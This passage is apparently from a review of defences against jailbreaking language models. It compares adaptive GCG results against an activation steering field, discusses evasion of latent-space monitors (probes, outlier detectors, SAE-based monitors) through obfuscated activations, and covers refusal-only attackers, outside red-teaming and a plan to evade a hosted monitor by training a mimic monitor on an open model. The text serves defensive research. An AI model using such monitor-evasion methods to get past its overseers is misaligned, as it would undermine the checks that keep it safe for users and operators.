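Chen and colleagues ran two adaptive versions of GCG against the steering field, the small network that gives each activation its own push towards refusal. They tested Mistral 7B and measured the average StrongREJECT score, shown here out of 100. In one version, the attacker searched for suffixes on the model with steering switched on. In the other, the attacker also had access to the network and searched for suffixes that would be hard for it to correct. The researchers do not state how many search steps either attack used.

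| Test on Mistral 7B | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 |
| Steering field, ordinary GCG | 7.1 |
| Steering field, search on the steered model | 12.6 |
| Steering field, search using the network | 15.5 |

An attacker who knew the defence roughly doubled the harm score, but the steering field still removed about three quarters of the harm measured without a defence. Full knowledge of the defence raised the score only three points more than searching on the steered model did.

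These scores are averages, so they can't be converted into success rates, but they do limit how high those rates could have been. If an answer counts as a success when it scores above 50, the stronger attack succeeded at most 31% of the time, because a higher rate would have raised its average score above 15.5. The actual rate could have been well below 31%, or near it if most of the successful answers were only moderately harmful.

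The simpler attack seems not to have run long enough. The researchers report how close each search came to its goal, with lower values being better for the attacker. The search on the steered model ended at 0.96, while the search that used the network ended at 0.82, even though it had an additional goal to meet, which can only make a low value harder to reach. The second search must therefore have found suffixes that would also have improved the first search's result. A stronger optimiser could probably raise the 12.6, and perhaps the 15.5 as well.

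The tests covered one model and one family of attacks, so the results may not hold for Llama 3 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B, on which the field also performed well against ordinary suffixes.

### Developers who attack their own defence

The low rates for RTV and the steering field both come from tests run by the defences' own developers. The results may still be right, and any adaptive test is better than none. But developers have less reason than outsiders to keep improving an attack once the defence appears to hold. The gap between the two tests of JBShield on Llama 3 8B shows how much this can affect the results.

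Circuit Breakers, the fine-tuning method, has a similar history. Derya and Sunar report that Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate against both released models after making three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation. That attack feeds vectors into the model instead of text, which only someone running the model themselves can do, so the result is less relevant to a hosted service.

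The 7% for RTV and the score of 15.5 for the steering field are therefore best read as minimum estimates of what a capable white-box attacker could achieve. No independent researchers appear to have tested either defence with attacks adapted to it.

### What makes monitors harder to evade

The problem extends beyond JBShield and RTV. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) evaded several kinds of monitor, including probes, outlier detectors and monitors built on sparse autoencoders.

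The monitors rarely missed ordinary jailbreaks. Probes for Llama 3 8B were trained on harmless and plain harmful text, with no jailbreaks among the examples, and tested on successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and other attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, two kinds of trained probe caught over 90% of the prompts for the typical attack. Probes that read the model's answer did best. Probes based on the difference in means did worse, which matters because many of the simpler defences use that direction. A defender who already has labelled prompts can train a better probe from them with little extra work.

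Attackers who had to use real text were also less successful than those who could feed vectors directly into the model. Text suffixes lowered the detection rate of every probe tested, but only partly. In that test, the attacker could see the model's output probabilities and the monitor's score but could not compute gradients, so the weaker result may be due to this limited access as well as the need to use text.

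Bailey and colleagues also looked for a single text suffix that would evade a monitor on many requests. They did not find one, though one may still exist. Each request needed its own search, whereas ordinary GCG suffixes often work on several requests. If this difference holds up, a monitor would prevent people from copying suffixes published by others.

Evading a monitor can also make the model's answers worse. In a separate experiment, the researchers monitored a model for signs that it was writing SQL, a language for querying databases, and ran its code to check whether it returned the right entries. When they evaded the monitor, the model still wrote SQL, but more of the code was wrong. This suggests that an attacker who wants help with a difficult task may have to accept a worse answer. However, the task was harmless, and the researchers didn't find that a similar loss stopped their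 jailbreaks from working, so it is unclear how much this protects against dangerous requests.

Retraining a monitor on past evasions seems less promising. The researchers attacked and retrained a monitor for more than 70 rounds, and the attacker could still find new activations that got past it. They also tried training the model itself to be easier to monitor, but describe this work only as exploratory.

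### Attackers who see only refusals

All the attacks on JBShield, RTV and the steering field assumed white-box access. That is realistic for an open model, but anyone running the model themselves could also switch the defence off. For a monitor on a hosted service, the more relevant attacker is a customer who sees answers and refusals but not weights, activations or scores.

This attacker can't run GCG directly, so they must either hope that suffixes from an open model transfer or use a method that needs no inside information. Zhang and colleagues estimate in their survey of attacks that PAIR sends about 20 queries to the target, compared with about 10,000 for SAA, which also needs the model's output probabilities. An attacker who can see only whether the model refuses is therefore more likely to reword the request than to optimise a suffix, and RTV is weakest against rewording.

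Published tests of deployed systems show mixed results. Kramár and colleagues, who worked on the Gemini probes, found that their chosen probe caught nearly all prompts made with existing jailbreak methods, but they write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They cite Nasr and others (2025), who argue that such a reduction is extremely difficult and may be impossible. They also report early success in automating adaptive attacks with AlphaEvolve, which may make adaptive testing easier for both defenders and attackers.

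Anthropic's system has faced more outside testing. Cunningham and colleagues recruited people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that pays outsiders to find security flaws. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes (UK AISI and US CAISI) and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions. People who can change their approach after each refusal test a defence better than a fixed set of prompts does. Their results are evidence of how the system fares against attackers outside the company, but not of how the probe would fare against someone who could compute its score.

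The 1.4% attack success rate for the probe that reads every layer is even weaker evidence, because the attackers in those exchanges were targeting earlier systems and could not adapt to the probe.

White-box tests leave out one advantage of a hosted monitor, which is that its operator can count every failed attempt against the attacker. Suppose someone makes 20 attempts with PAIR against a monitor like RTV, which catches 58% of them and flags 5% of harmless prompts. The attacker would set off about 12 alarms on average, while an ordinary user sending 20 prompts would set off one. An operator who limits accounts with repeated alarms could stop the attack before it succeeds, even though the monitor misses many individual prompts. Kramár and colleagues likewise suggest combining their probes with measures that act on users.

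An attacker might get around that protection by building a similar monitor on an open model, finding suffixes that evade it, and sending only the finished prompts to the hosted service. The attacks on JBShield, RTV and the steering field each used one model for both the search and the test, so they do not show how often such suffixes would work on a different model.
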